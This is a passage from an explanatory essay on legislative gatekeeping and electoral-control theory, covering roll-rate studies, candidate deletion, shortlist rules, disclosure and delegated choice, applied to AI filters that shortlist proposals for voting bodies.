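One way to allow for preferences is to compare individual members. In the worked example, the chamber's median is at 0 and the majority's is at 0.3. A majority-party member with a favourite policy of 0.2 and a minority member with a favourite of −0.2 are equally far from the chamber's median. Without a gate, each loses on 200 of the 1,000 bills that pass, a roll rate of 20%. If the majority can block bills, the member at 0.2 never loses on a bill that passes, because the gatekeeper has stopped every bill she would have opposed. The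 member at −0.2 still loses on 200 bills, but now out of 700, which is 29%. The cartel model therefore predicts a large difference between two members who would have the same record if only preferences mattered.

In the 1994 election, the Republicans gained 52 seats and took control of the House for the first time in forty years. Carson and colleagues used this change to test whether control of the agenda protects the majority party's members. If it does, the protection should have moved from the Democrats to the Republicans, even after allowing for changes in members' preferences. Their results supported this. They also found that the new Republican leaders behaved much as the Democrats had, although many observers thought the Republicans had used the majority's powers more aggressively.

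The Italian study also controlled for preferences, measured by each party's distance from the chamber's median, and still found higher roll rates for opposition parties than for governing parties. This is better evidence of gatekeeping than the raw gap between 20% and nearly zero, since opposition parties often sit further from the centre. But both studies depend on measuring members' or parties' positions correctly, and researchers usually infer positions in Congress from members' votes.

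### Votes that have already passed through the gate

Clinton (2007), in *Lawmaking and Roll Calls*, points out that if a party controls which bills come to a vote, the votes are partly a result of the power that researchers are trying to detect. Suppose two members' preferred policies are at 0 and 0.3 on a scale, and a gatekeeper blocks every bill that would divide them. They will vote the same way on every bill that reaches a vote. A researcher who estimates their positions from those votes will put them at the same point, and may conclude that the majority has few rolls because its median member agrees with the chamber's, when the blocking produced the apparent agreement.

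Clinton tested for party gatekeeping in Congresses from 1967 to 2000, using only successful final passage votes. If the majority party blocks every bill that would divide its own median member from the chamber's, the two members should be indistinguishable in a statistical model of those votes. If they differ, some bills that divided them must have reached the floor and passed. Clinton found little support for party gatekeeping.

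Clinton tested the main rival theory in the same way and found equally little support. That theory holds that policies stay in place because a minority of senators can filibuster a bill, delaying it indefinitely, and because the president can veto it. Among the studies he reviewed, some favoured party gatekeeping, a similar number favoured the rival theory, and one favoured neither.

Clinton's result is evidence against a perfect gatekeeper, one that never lets through a bill it should have stopped, but it is much weaker evidence against an imperfect one. A party that blocked nine in ten of the bills that would pass over the opposition of most of its members would change many outcomes. It could still fail the test because the remaining bills would appear in the voting record. The test also assumes that members vote only on policy and along a single left-to-right scale. If they sometimes vote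 to impress their constituents, the model may separate two members for reasons unrelated to the agenda.

### What happens when the rules differ

A better test would change the gatekeeper's powers while leaving the members as they are. Cox, Kousser and McCubbins (2010), in *Party Power or Preferences?*, looked for cases close to this in Colorado and California. In Colorado, the change came in 1988, when voters approved GAVEL ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator"), a state constitutional amendment that guarantees each bill a committee vote and, if the committee approves it, a floor vote. In both states, the study found that majority rolls were more frequent when the majority lacked control of the agenda.

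Evidence on the direction of policy was stronger than evidence on rolls. Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, a page of notes on an earlier version of the study, describes rolls as rare both with and without agenda control and calls the difference very weak. But without agenda control, far more bills passed that moved policy away from the majority party, to the left in Colorado, where Republicans held the majority, and to the right in California, where Democrats did. Not all of these bills rolled the majority, possibly because many majority members decided to support a popular bill once it was sure to get a vote.

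Minority parties still did badly when the majority had lost control of the agenda, so blocking accounts for only part of the majority's advantage. According to the Wikisum notes on the published article, the result suggests that leaders' ability to persuade their members matters even more than their formal powers. That doesn't follow, because members' preferences alone could explain the result. The chamber's median member is usually much closer to the majority party than to the minority, as Wiseman and Wright's estimates for the House illustrate, so the minority will lose many votes even when everyone votes freely.

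A change of rules can also change which bills people write. When every bill is guaranteed a vote, members of the minority have more reason to draft bills that will split the majority, and perhaps bills meant only to embarrass it. Some of the extra rolls may therefore come from bills that nobody would have written under the old rules. This is still an effect of gatekeeping, but the cartel model describes a different one, in which a fixed set of blocked bills is released.

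Majority leaders in the US Senate have much weaker formal control over the agenda than those in the House. The Senate has no equivalent of the House Rules Committee to shield bills from unwanted amendments, and senators can often propose amendments on unrelated subjects. If formal rules keep the majority's roll rate low, it should be higher in the Senate. In *Negative Agenda Control in the Senate and House* (2007), Sean Gailmard and Jeffery Jenkins found no significant difference between the two chambers' majority roll rates on comparable bills. *Minority Party Capacity in Congress* cites this and later work to conclude that the two majorities have virtually the same power to block, even though the House's rules favour the majority far more.

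Supporters of cartel theory can reply that Senate leaders have other means of keeping bills off the floor. But the filibuster might also hold down the Senate's roll rate without any help from the majority party. Suppose the majority has 55 senators and all 45 in the minority support a bill. If 51 votes were enough, six members of the majority could join them and pass it. If the bill needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, 15 would have to join. A bill with between six and 14 supporters in the majority would therefore roll the party under a 51-vote rule, but the filibuster stops it without the party's leaders having to block it. The two chambers may have similar roll rates because different obstacles happen to stop about as many bills in each.

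### Ninety-nine state chambers

America's state legislatures offer many more comparisons, because they have 99 chambers with widely differing rules. *Legislative Organization and the Second Face of Power* (2013), by Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman, compared these chambers using data from the 1999–2000 legislative session. It tested whether bills passed less often against the votes of most of the majority party in chambers whose rules gave that party more ways to stop a bill.

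In the working paper, majority roll rates were about 3.5 percentage points lower where committees could block bills. They were about 5.4 points lower where the majority could block bills both in committee and through the calendar, which determines what comes up on the floor. The larger effect makes sense because a bill that gets through committee can still be blocked through the calendar. According to Shor and Kistner's summary of the 2013 article, roll rates were also lower where the majority party chose committee members.

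Nebraska had a roll rate of 20.5%. Candidates for its legislature run without party labels, and parties don't organise its work, so its "majority party" is just the party to which most members belong. The figure gives a rough idea of how often a majority might lose if it couldn't act as a group. Nebraska's parties lack control of the agenda, but they also lack leaders to collect votes or punish disloyalty, and members who ran without a label owe the party less. Comparing Nebraska with another state therefore measures the effect of party organisation as a whole, not just of agenda control.

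The null results help show when gatekeeping works. Having a rules committee made no difference by itself. A committee with that name may have little real power over the calendar, or leaders may exercise the same power through another office. The study also found no effect in part-time "citizen" legislatures, whose members usually have other jobs, or in chambers where all members vote on committee seats. The last result fits the theory well, because committee members chosen by the whole chamber don't owe their seats to the majority party and have less reason to block bills on its behalf. According to Shor and Kistner, a later article by Jackman (2014) also found that whole-chamber votes on committee membership weaken majority gatekeeping, as do procedures that let a majority of members pull a particular bill out of committee.

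Cox and McCubbins argued that appeals to the floor usually take too much effort to matter as a way around a gatekeeper. Jackman's finding suggests that at least some of these appeals do matter in the states. They may work partly as a threat, since a chair has less to gain from blocking a bill if she knows that members can easily take it away from her.

All this evidence comes from comparing chambers at one point in time. States with strong gatekeeping rules may differ in other ways that also affect roll rates. A united majority, for example, might be more willing to give its leaders strong powers and would also be rolled less often even without them. The null results make this explanation somewhat less likely, because the differences appear mainly where the theory predicts. But a null result in a smaller group of chambers can also mean the group was too small to reveal a modest effect.

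### Different roll rates under the same rules

Shor and Kistner followed the same chambers over time, collecting 687,415 floor votes from all 50 states between 2011 and 2023. On average, 1.2% of votes rolled the majority party. The rate was 1.6% under Republican majorities and 0.4% under Democratic ones.

Different rules in Republican and Democratic states don't explain this gap, because it also appears within chambers that changed hands. In New Hampshire's House, the majority roll rate was 4.5% under the Republicans, fell to 0.9% when the Democrats took over for the 2013–2014 session, and rose to 20% when the Republicans returned. In Colorado, the rate was more than ten times as high under Republican majorities as under Democratic ones. Most states that had majorities of both parties showed the same pattern, with exceptions including Louisiana and Pennsylvania.

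These results support Krehbiel's objection that a constant power can't explain a varying rate. The rules on committees and calendars seldom change from one session to the next, so they can't have caused these swings. The theory can still hold if we distinguish, as Crombez and colleagues do, between a right to block and the power it gives. Republicans in New Hampshire had much the same formal tools as Democrats but did not, or could not, use them to the same effect. But if the right and the power differ, we can't tell from a chamber's rules how much gatekeeping goes on there.

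Divisions inside the majority party explain part of the difference. Republican majorities with a wider spread of views had more rolls, and the Republicans closest to the Democrats were the most likely to vote with them against their own party. The minority party often sponsored the bills involved. Under Republican majorities, 5.8% of the bills with only Democratic sponsors rolled the majority, compared with 0.9% of those with only Republican sponsors. Among Democratic majorities, a wider spread of views made no clear difference, and Shor and Kistner say they cannot explain why.

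Shor and Kistner found that, within a given chamber, each additional unit of distance between the two parties' medians went with about 33 more rolls of a Republican majority in a two-year session. The distance ranged from 0.26 in one Rhode Island Senate to 3.3 in one Colorado House. Democratic majorities showed no such relationship. Many political scientists would expect polarisation to reduce rolls, because conditional party government, a prominent alternative to cartel theory, holds that members give their leaders more power as the parties move apart. A possible reason for the Republican result is that most of a party can move away from the centre while a moderate wing stays behind, and the moderates then agree with the other party more often.

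One finding does fit Cox and McCubbins's point that pressure from an executive of the other party makes control harder. Democratic majorities' roll rate was about 0.2 percentage points higher when the governor was a Republican, a difference equal to about half their average rate of 0.4%.

Organised interests might get bills past gatekeepers in a similar way. In Van Parys's model, an interest group was so successful that the vote it feared never took place. A group can also want a vote that the majority's leaders want to avoid, and it can offer wavering members campaign money or support at home for helping to bring the bill up. Shor and Kistner found that Republican majorities had most of their trouble on economic subjects, including taxes, insurance and construction. Their highest roll rate was on small-business bills, nearly twice the rate for the next subject. Businesses and trade associations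 lobby heavily on all of these subjects. The study didn't test whether lobbying caused the rolls, and economic bills may simply divide Republicans more than other bills.

Shor and Kistner's percentages need some care because they cover amendments and procedural motions as well as final votes. A roll rate also depends on the number of other votes. A majority that suffers ten rolls in 500 votes has a rate of 2%. If it brings up 500 more of its own bills without being rolled, the rate falls to 1%, although the majority is no better at blocking than before. Shor and Kistner therefore used the number of rolls, not the rate, when they studied polarisation.

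### How large the effect is

The best estimate of the effect of formal blocking powers comes from the 99 chambers. If majority roll rates are 5.4 points lower where the majority controls both committees and the calendar, then for every 1,000 bills that pass, roughly 54 fewer pass over the majority party's objections. Committee blocking alone would account for about 35. Each of these bills that a gatekeeper stopped is a missed approval. These numbers may not apply to more recent legislatures. The reduction from committee blocking alone, 3.5 points, is nearly three times the whole average roll rate that Shor and Kistner found for 2011 to 2023, so either the period or the way of counting votes makes a large difference.

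The effect on policy as a whole may be much smaller than one would expect from the number of blocked bills. In the worked example, a gatekeeper who blocked 5.4% of the issues would have a favourite policy 0.054 from the chamber's median and would shift the average outcome by the square of that distance, about 0.003 on a scale two units long. Real bills are spread less evenly than the issues in the example. Legislatures pass many uncontroversial bills that no gatekeeper would want to stop, and the 54 missing ones are likely to concern subjects on which the parties disagree. The average effect across all policy could therefore be tiny even if the effect on, say, abortion or rents was large.

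We can be fairly confident that gatekeeping changes some of what legislatures pass. The evidence from Colorado and California and the comparison of 99 chambers both support this conclusion, and neither depends on treating a low roll rate as proof of blocking. The size of the effect and its mechanism are much less certain. Howard and Provins (2026), in *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design*, note that theories still disagree about which part of the process gives the majority its advantage, with Cox and McCubbins stressing committees, Anzia and Jackman the floor calendar, and Krehbiel the power of the chamber's median member.

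Better voting data won't show how large the effect of gatekeeping is, because most of the relevant bills never get a vote. State legislators introduced just over a million bills in the period that Shor and Kistner studied, and the typical bill died without any vote. Some of those bills would have passed if they had come up for one. To find out how many, researchers would have to estimate how members would have voted on them, and anyone measuring the effect of an AI filter will have to do the same for the proposals it withholds.

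## Removing options from a list of several

When a committee chair blocks a bill, the existing law stays in force. Many AI filters instead cut a long list to a short one, from which the voting body picks a winner. If a filter removes one grant application, the panel gives the money to another applicant. Who gains from a deletion depends on how the members rank the remaining options and which voting rule they use.

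Suppose an assembly of 100 members has to choose one plan for an empty site. Plan A is a car park, and plans B and C are two designs for a garden. Forty members rank the plans A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, B, A. In a plurality vote, each member votes for one plan and the plan with the most votes wins.

| Plans on the list | Plurality vote | Plurality winner | Plan that beats every other one to one |
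|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A 40, B 35, C 25 | A | B |
| A, B | B 60, A 40 | B | B |
| A, C | C 60, A 40 | C | C |
| B, C | B 75, C 25 | B | B |

A wins the three-way vote even though 60 members rank it last, because those members split their votes between the two gardens. Deleting C gives its 25 votes to B, and deleting B gives its 35 votes to C. In either case, the remaining garden beats A by 60 to 40. Someone who controls the filter can therefore make any of the three plans win by deleting at most one option.

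Blocking a single bill changes the outcome only if the bill would have passed. Here, C would have lost the three-way vote, yet deleting it changes the winner from A to B. An auditor who checked only whether the members would have adopted each withheld plan would miss this.

Such a deletion can also occur without any intent to steer the decision. A filter that removes near-duplicates might drop C because it is a second garden plan, and the members would then get B, which 60 of them prefer to A. If the filter dropped B instead, they would get C, although 75 of them prefer B to C.

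The AI would lose most of this power if the assembly used a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every rival head-to-head. Here that is B, which beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25. Deleting A or C would make no difference, because B would still beat whatever is left. Only deleting B would change the result, and B is a missed approval, so the auditor's question would now reveal the problem.

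But there may be no Condorcet winner. In the three-member cycle from the discussion of voting order, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The filter can then make any option win by deleting the one that beats it. If it deletes A, B wins. If it deletes B, C wins, and if it deletes C, A wins. Such cycles don't arise on the left-to-right scale of the earlier examples, but they can when a decision has more than one dimension.

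### Which voting rules resist deletion

Computer scientists study deletion as a form of "electoral control", which *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) defines as a class of attacks in which whoever oversees an election alters its structure to get a preferred outcome. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began this work in 1992 with "How hard is it to control an election?". They imagined a chair who knows how every voter ranks the candidates and wants a particular one to win. In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) added the case of a chair who only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning.

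In both cases the chair may delete up to a fixed number of candidates. A voting rule is "immune" if no deletion can achieve the chair's aim. If deletions sometimes work, the rule is "vulnerable" when a computer can always find a successful one quickly, and "resistant" when finding one is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

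The table labels these three grades "impossible", "easy" and "hard". Its entries come from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, the survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) and, for the Bucklin rule, *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* by Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014).

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Making an option win by deleting others | Stopping an option by deleting others |
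|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Hard | Hard |
| Condorcet | Beats every rival one to one | Easy | Impossible |
| Approval | Most voters approve it | Easy | Impossible |
| Borda | Most points, with more points for higher places | Hard | Easy |
| Schulze | Strongest chains of one-to-one wins | Hard | Easy |
| Bucklin | Needs the fewest top places to reach a majority | Hard | Hard |

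Under the Condorcet rule, a chair who wants C to win can delete every option that C fails to beat. Under plurality, each deletion moves votes to the remaining options, including other rivals of C, so the chair can't judge the deletions one at a time. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also point out that if a lone option always wins, no rule can be immune to a chair who wants to make a particular option win, because the chair can delete all the others.

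The "impossible" results in the last column hold only under the rule that the chair may not delete the candidate he wants to stop. The formal problem includes this rule because the task would otherwise be trivial. An AI filter is not bound by this rule, so it can stop a proposal by deleting it.

The result for approval voting also assumes that voters approve the same options whatever else is on the list. Suppose each of the 100 assembly members approves only his or her favourite plan. After C is removed, A still leads B by 40 approvals to 35. But the 25 members who approved only C now approve none of the remaining plans. If they decide to approve B, it wins by 60 to 40.

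The Schulze rule always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, but otherwise its choice can depend on a losing option. In an example from *Control in Computational Social Choice*, 18 people vote on four candidates, and d wins although a beats d by 10 to 8. This happens because d beats b by 11 to 7 and b beats a by 11 to 7, which gives d a stronger chain of wins over a than a has over d. When the chair deletes b, this chain disappears, and a, c and d tie.

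*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) studies the deletion of options under two procedures that parliaments use to choose among several versions of a bill. One application is the power to decide which motions and bills reach the agenda. In the amendment procedure, common in the United States and Britain, the chamber votes on two versions at a time in a fixed order, and each winner faces the next version. In the successive procedure, used in Germany and Denmark among others, the chamber goes down the list and adopts the first version that a majority prefers to all the versions after it. Yang proved that finding the deletions that make a chosen version win is computationally easy under the amendment procedure but hard under the successive one.

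Even if a deletion that changes the outcome is hard to compute in general, it can be easy to find by hand in a small case. In one of Yang's examples, three voters rank four versions a, b, c, d; d, a, b, c; and b, c, a, d. The order of consideration is a, b, c, d. Under the amendment procedure a wins, since it beats each of the others. Under the successive procedure a fails, because only one voter prefers it to all three later versions, and b wins. If a filter deletes d, a wins under the successive procedure too, because two of the three voters prefer it to both remaining versions.

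Deletion can have equally indirect effects when a city funds several projects from one budget. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, give an example with a budget of 2 and three projects. The most popular project costs 1, the next costs 2 and the least popular costs 1. The city funds projects in order of popularity, skipping any it can't afford, so it funds the first and the third. If someone deletes the first, the city spends the whole budget on the second, and the third loses its funding even though no one deleted it.

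Faliszewski and colleagues found that a computer can quickly work out the best deletions under this common rule, unless the projects' costs are extremely large numbers. Under two newer rules designed to share money more fairly among groups of voters, the task is NP-complete even if all projects cost the same. The researchers also suggest a benign use for the calculation, which is to measure how close a losing project came to winning. The fewer rivals we would have to remove for it to win, the closer it came.

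### Why hard calculations offer little protection

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick treat computational hardness as a defence, since a chair can't exploit deletions he can't find. Researchers are still proving that particular cases are hard. *Coalition Tactics* (2026), for instance, reports that deleting parties to help a coalition in a parliamentary election remains hard even in a simplified version of the problem. But these results concern the worst cases as lists grow, so they give little assurance to a body that votes on only a few options.

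With 20 options, there are 524,288 ways to delete any number of a chosen option's 19 rivals, including none. A computer can quickly count the votes for each. Even with 1,000 options, there are only 499,500 ways to delete one or two of the chosen option's 999 rivals. The number of ways becomes unmanageable only when both the list and the permitted number of deletions are large.

Polyakovskiy and colleagues tested how hard the problems are in practice, using 627 sets of real rankings from sources such as city elections and skating championships. They used standard optimisation software on a desktop computer to look for the fewest deletions that would make the first-listed candidate win. Under plurality, the software found the minimum in every case, taking less than a second in 613 of them and about five minutes in the slowest. Bucklin elections were harder, and one case took about eight and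 a half hours, but the software solved all of those too. They concluded that a proof of hardness is "not a secure protection".

The evidence is strongest for short lists, since 523 of the 627 sets had fewer than ten candidates. There is less evidence for long lists with many voters, because the sets with 100 to 199 candidates had only four or five voters each.

A filter with a long list, however, has an easier task than the chair in these studies. Polyakovskiy and colleagues assume that the chair deletes as few candidates as possible to avoid being noticed, but a filter that has to cut 1,000 proposals to ten must delete 990 anyway, so the number of deletions would arouse no suspicion. If the assembly uses the Condorcet rule, someone who wants a particular proposal to win can keep it along with any nine that it beats head to head. Finding those nine requires no difficult search.

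Not knowing how people will vote could stop such a person. The formal models assume that the chair knows every ranking. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a university department where, after endless discussions, everyone knows everyone else's position. An AI system with access to years of votes and comments might make good estimates, and they needn't be perfect. In the garden example, deleting C makes B win if at least 16 of C's 25 supporters prefer B to A. Deleting B makes C win if at least 26 of B's 35 supporters prefer C to A.

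A filter can also change the winner without anyone predicting how people will vote. Most filters apply a criterion to the whole list, so they remove groups of similar proposals together. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) describes a formal variant of control in which deleting one candidate means deleting a whole group. If a criterion removes all but one of the garden plans, the garden vote is no longer split. If it removes all of them, the car park wins. The person who wrote the criterion may have intended neither result and only wanted to exclude proposals with missing budget figures.

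### How long should a shortlist be?

Institutions have long divided a decision between one party that draws up a shortlist and another that chooses from it. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) traces such arrangements back to the choice of bishops in the sixth century. In Mexico, the president proposes three names for a seat on the Supreme Court and the Senate picks one. In a US civil service version that looks more like an AI filter, examiners gave each applicant a numerical score, and the hiring manager had to choose from the top three.

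To see how the length of the list, k, shifts power, suppose there are four candidates. The lister ranks them a, b, c, d, while the chooser ranks them c, b, a, d. Each knows the other's ranking.

| Length of list (k) | The lister's best list | The chooser's pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | a, d | a |
| 3 | a, b, d | b |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | c |

With a list of two, the lister still gets a by pairing it with d, whom nobody wants. With a list of three, the lister can't get a, because the list must contain b or c and the chooser prefers both to a. The lister then does best by leaving out c, so that the chooser picks b.

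From a list of k names, the chooser picks the one he likes best, so he must prefer the winner to at least k − 1 other candidates. This rules out his k − 1 least favourite candidates, but the lister gets his favourite among the rest. Barberà and Coelho note that the outcome is the same as if the chooser struck out k − 1 candidates and the lister then appointed anyone who remained.

This is weak protection when the original list is long. Suppose a filter cuts 500 proposals to ten, and a single official chooses one. If the person who controls the filter knows the official's ranking, he can get any proposal chosen except her nine least favourite. Even a shortlist of 250 would guarantee only that she gets one of her favourite 251. If the shortlist of ten were random, the best proposal on it would on average be about her 46th favourite. A random filter does much less harm here than a self-interested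 one, because it doesn't deliberately surround one proposal with nine worse ones. In the left-to-right example with a single gatekeeper, however, a random filter could leave the median member worse off than a self-interested one.

Candidates whom nobody wants are useful to the lister for the same reason. If d had not applied, a list of two would have had to include b or c, and the chooser would have picked that candidate over a. Barberà and Coelho observe that adding undesirable candidates, or near-copies of others, is an obvious way to manipulate such a rule. A city that judges its filter only by how many proposals reach the assembly could therefore be reassured by a list full of proposals no member would support.

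If the two parties deal with each other repeatedly, the chooser can threaten to pick d whenever the lister offers only a and d. The lister, who likes d least, may then offer a and b and accept b. Barberà and Coelho show that such threats can sometimes improve the outcome for the chooser. Against an AI filter, the threat works only if the members know what is missing and somebody who can change the filter cares about the result.

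Dividing the lister's job among several people can help the chooser more reliably. In another of Barberà and Coelho's examples, three listers choose three names from six candidates. Two of them favour a, while the third favours f, who is also the chooser's favourite. If the majority controls the whole list, it leaves out f, and a wins. If each lister votes for one name and the top three go forward, the third lister can always get f onto the list, and f wins. Barberà and Coelho later studied how the balance of power changes with the number of votes each lister has and the length of the list (*Balancing the power to appoint officers*, 2017).

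### Choosing the next proposal after each vote

A filter can only screen proposals that others have submitted. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a much more powerful agenda setter, who writes the proposals herself and chooses each one after seeing the last vote's result. In each round, the members vote between her proposal and the current policy, and the winner becomes the current policy for the next round. Only the policy that wins the final round takes effect.

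Their example has four policies. The setter ranks them w, x, y, z, and z is the current policy. Three voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

A majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and another prefers w to x. The setter proposes y, then x, then w. She ends with w, her favourite policy, although all three voters prefer z to w.

Voters 1 and 3 accept y at the start even if they see this coming. If y is rejected, the setter still has two rounds, in which she can move policy from z to y and then to x. If y is accepted, she can move policy to x and then to w. The first vote is therefore a choice between ending at x and ending at w, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. The voters would all be better off if they could agree to keep z, but none of them can rely on the others to stick to the agreement.

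The setter's ability to adapt as she goes matters, because if she had to announce a fixed sequence of proposals in advance, voters who looked ahead could hold her to x. Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, a setter who can adapt always gets her favourite policy if the members' preferences are "manipulable". Preferences are manipulable if, for every policy other than her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer.

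The condition fails on the single left-to-right scale, because no majority prefers another policy to the median member's favourite. It almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions. It holds for any decision if the setter can add payments or local projects to her proposals. In that case, three rounds are enough under majority rule.

This near-dictatorship depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite other research in which members can reopen the decision indefinitely and the setter has much less power. Their own model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and that only the setter can make proposals, so it describes an extreme case.

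A filter that acts once can't do the same. Suppose people submit w, x and y, and the members vote on whatever the filter lets through, with z always on the ballot as the existing policy. Whatever the filter selects, w can't win under plurality or the Condorcet rule, because every voter prefers z to w. If the filter lets through only y, y wins, but if it lets through only w or x, z wins.

The limit disappears if the filter can also delete z, as it could if z were another grant application rather than the existing policy. With only w and x on the list, w would win a majority. A filter that can cut a list to two options can make any submitted option win, provided that option beats at least one other head to head. An option that loses to every rival can win only if the filter removes all the others, or if the other votes split as they did for the car park. The filter cannot add an option that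 nobody submitted by deleting others.

A filter that acts repeatedly may come much closer to the setter's power. Suppose the assembly votes every month until a deadline, and people resubmit w, x and y each time. A filter that passes only y in the first month, x in the second and w in the third produces exactly the setter's sequence. The filter's inability to write its own proposals matters less as people submit more proposals and the assembly votes more often.

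## When nobody can see what was rejected

Members of Congress can find out that a chair is holding up a bill, but a city's assembly may have no sign that an AI filter dropped a resident's proposal. The shortlist looks the same whether the filter rejected a proposal the members wanted or nobody submitted it.

### Why voting bodies accept gatekeepers

The simplest reason to use a filter is lack of time. Suppose the assembly receives 1,000 proposals, of which 80 would win a majority, but its members can read only 120. If they pick 120 at random, they will find about ten of the 80 and miss the other 70. If a filter picks 120 that include 48 of the 80, they will miss 32. So it would be unfair to compare the filter only with an assembly that reads everything.

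A gatekeeper may also know more than the body it serves. Members of a congressional committee may study one subject for years, and some political scientists argue that the power to block bills makes their expertise more useful to the chamber. If a committee could only give advice, other members might dismiss it as special pleading. But when a committee lets through a bill it could have blocked, it shows that it expects the result to be better than the existing law. If a committee that usually sides with landlords lets a rent bill through, the chamber learns that even landlords' allies want the law changed. On this view, a sensible chamber makes it somewhat difficult, but not impossible, to take a bill away from a committee.

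The chamber can draw that conclusion only because it knows which way the committee leans. An assembly that doesn't know what its AI filter tends to block learns much less from seeing a rent proposal on the shortlist.

### An experiment with narrowed choices

There is some direct evidence that people can decide better when an AI system limits their options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a computer game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out the fire on one burning tile, while the other burning tiles could spread it to their neighbours.

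An AI system trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the player could choose only among tiles whose scores were close enough to the highest. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from a setting that allowed any burning tile to one that usually allowed only the highest-scoring tile.

Players did best when the margin was about a tenth of the range of scores. They then did 29.65% better on average than unaided players, who chose freely, and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Most of the improvement over unaided players therefore came from the AI's skill.

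The experiment's conditions were much more favourable than an assembly's. The AI and the players had the same goal, and the researchers could use the game's score to find the best margin. An assembly whose members disagree about rents has no such score. The players could also see the burning tiles the AI had ruled out, which appeared faded on the screen. The experiment therefore supports narrowing people's choices, but it doesn't test what happens when they can't see what the system removed.

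### When silence gives something away

Economists have a well-known argument that this kind of secrecy should break down. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls it the "unraveling" argument and traces it to work by Paul Milgrom in 1981. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument that year. The firm with the best news has good reason to publish it. Investors then infer that a silent firm doesn't have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news publishes too, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

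The same reasoning could apply to companies that run AI filters. Suppose ten companies each serve one city, and each knows how many popular proposals its filter withheld last year. The numbers are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The cities know these numbers but not which company has which. Each company can publish its number with proof or say nothing.

If every company stayed silent, each city would assume the average, 45. The five companies with 40 or fewer would do better to publish. The average among the silent companies would rise to 70, so those with 50 and 60 would publish. That would raise the average to 80, and the company with 70 would publish. The cities of the two remaining companies would now assume 85, so the company with 80 would publish too. Only the company with 90 would have nothing to gain from publishing, and its city could infer the number from its silence.

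This works because the cities know that every company has a number to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect a firm's share price but not its earnings. One answer is that shareholders may not know whether the manager has a forecast.

Suppose there are ten more companies that never counted what their filters withheld, and that their true numbers also average 45. They have no number to publish, and the cities can't tell them apart from companies that are hiding one. The companies with 50 or fewer still publish, but those with 60, 70, 80 and 90 now stay silent. The 14 silent companies average about 54, so their cities assume that number for each of them. A company whose filter withheld 90 popular proposals looks much better than it should, because cities can't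 distinguish it from the companies that never counted.

Someone reading an AI's shortlist is in a similar position. Suppose a member thinks there is a 50% chance that the filter blocks every proposal on rents. The chance that anyone submits one in a typical year is 30%, and this year's shortlist contains none. If the filter blocks such proposals, the shortlist will never contain one, but even if it doesn't block them, there is a 70% chance that the shortlist will contain none. The member should therefore raise her estimate only from 50% to about 59%. If she knew that somebody had submitted a rent proposal, as she would know about a bill in Congress, its absence from the shortlist would show that the filter had blocked it.

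Even people who know that someone is hiding information may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game in which a sender could reveal a piece of information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers treated silence too generously unless they got repeated feedback. Members who never learn what a filter withheld don't get that feedback.

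Unravelling also requires somebody who cares what the audience thinks. If members become suspicious, an AI filter with fixed criteria won't start revealing its rejections, although the company that runs it might. But the company may not know which disclosures would reassure people. If half the members want more proposals on rents and half want fewer, a list of blocked rent proposals will please some and anger others. The subtitle of the CLS Blue Sky Blog post describes this problem as "Non-Disclosure When the Audience's Preferences are Uncertain".

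### Setting a minimum standard

A voting body that can't see what a filter rejected can still decide what it will accept. Economists and computer scientists study this as delegated choice or delegated search. A "principal" (the voting body) relies on an "agent" (the filter) that sees all the options but may have different goals. The principal can't pay the agent to choose well, but it can announce in advance which options it will accept.

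*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) starts from the regulation of company mergers. A regulator can examine the merger a firm proposes but can't see which other mergers the firm considered. Suppose one merger would bring the firm 10 and cost consumers 2, for a total gain of 8. Another would bring the firm 6 and consumers 5, for a total gain of 11. If the regulator approves any merger with a positive total, the firm proposes the first. If the regulator approves only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm has to propose the second, which is better overall.

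Under the stricter rule, the regulator turns down a gain of 8 and gets nothing if the first merger is the only one available. Armstrong and Vickers found that the regulator should still forbid some good projects in the hope of getting better ones. For a voting body, this means refusing some proposals that it prefers to the status quo.

The benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are five options, and the value of each to the body is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The body gets 0 if it adopts nothing. If it could see all five, it would choose the best, which is worth 0.83 on average. But a filter screens all five and passes on only one.

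If the filter's preferences are unrelated to the body's, the filter's favourite option is worth 0.50 to the body on average. Suppose the body announces that it will accept only an option worth more than 0.6, and the filter forwards its favourite among those that qualify. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the five options qualifies. The one the filter picks is worth 0.8 on average, halfway between 0.6 and 1, so the body can expect 0.92 × 0.8, or about 0.74.

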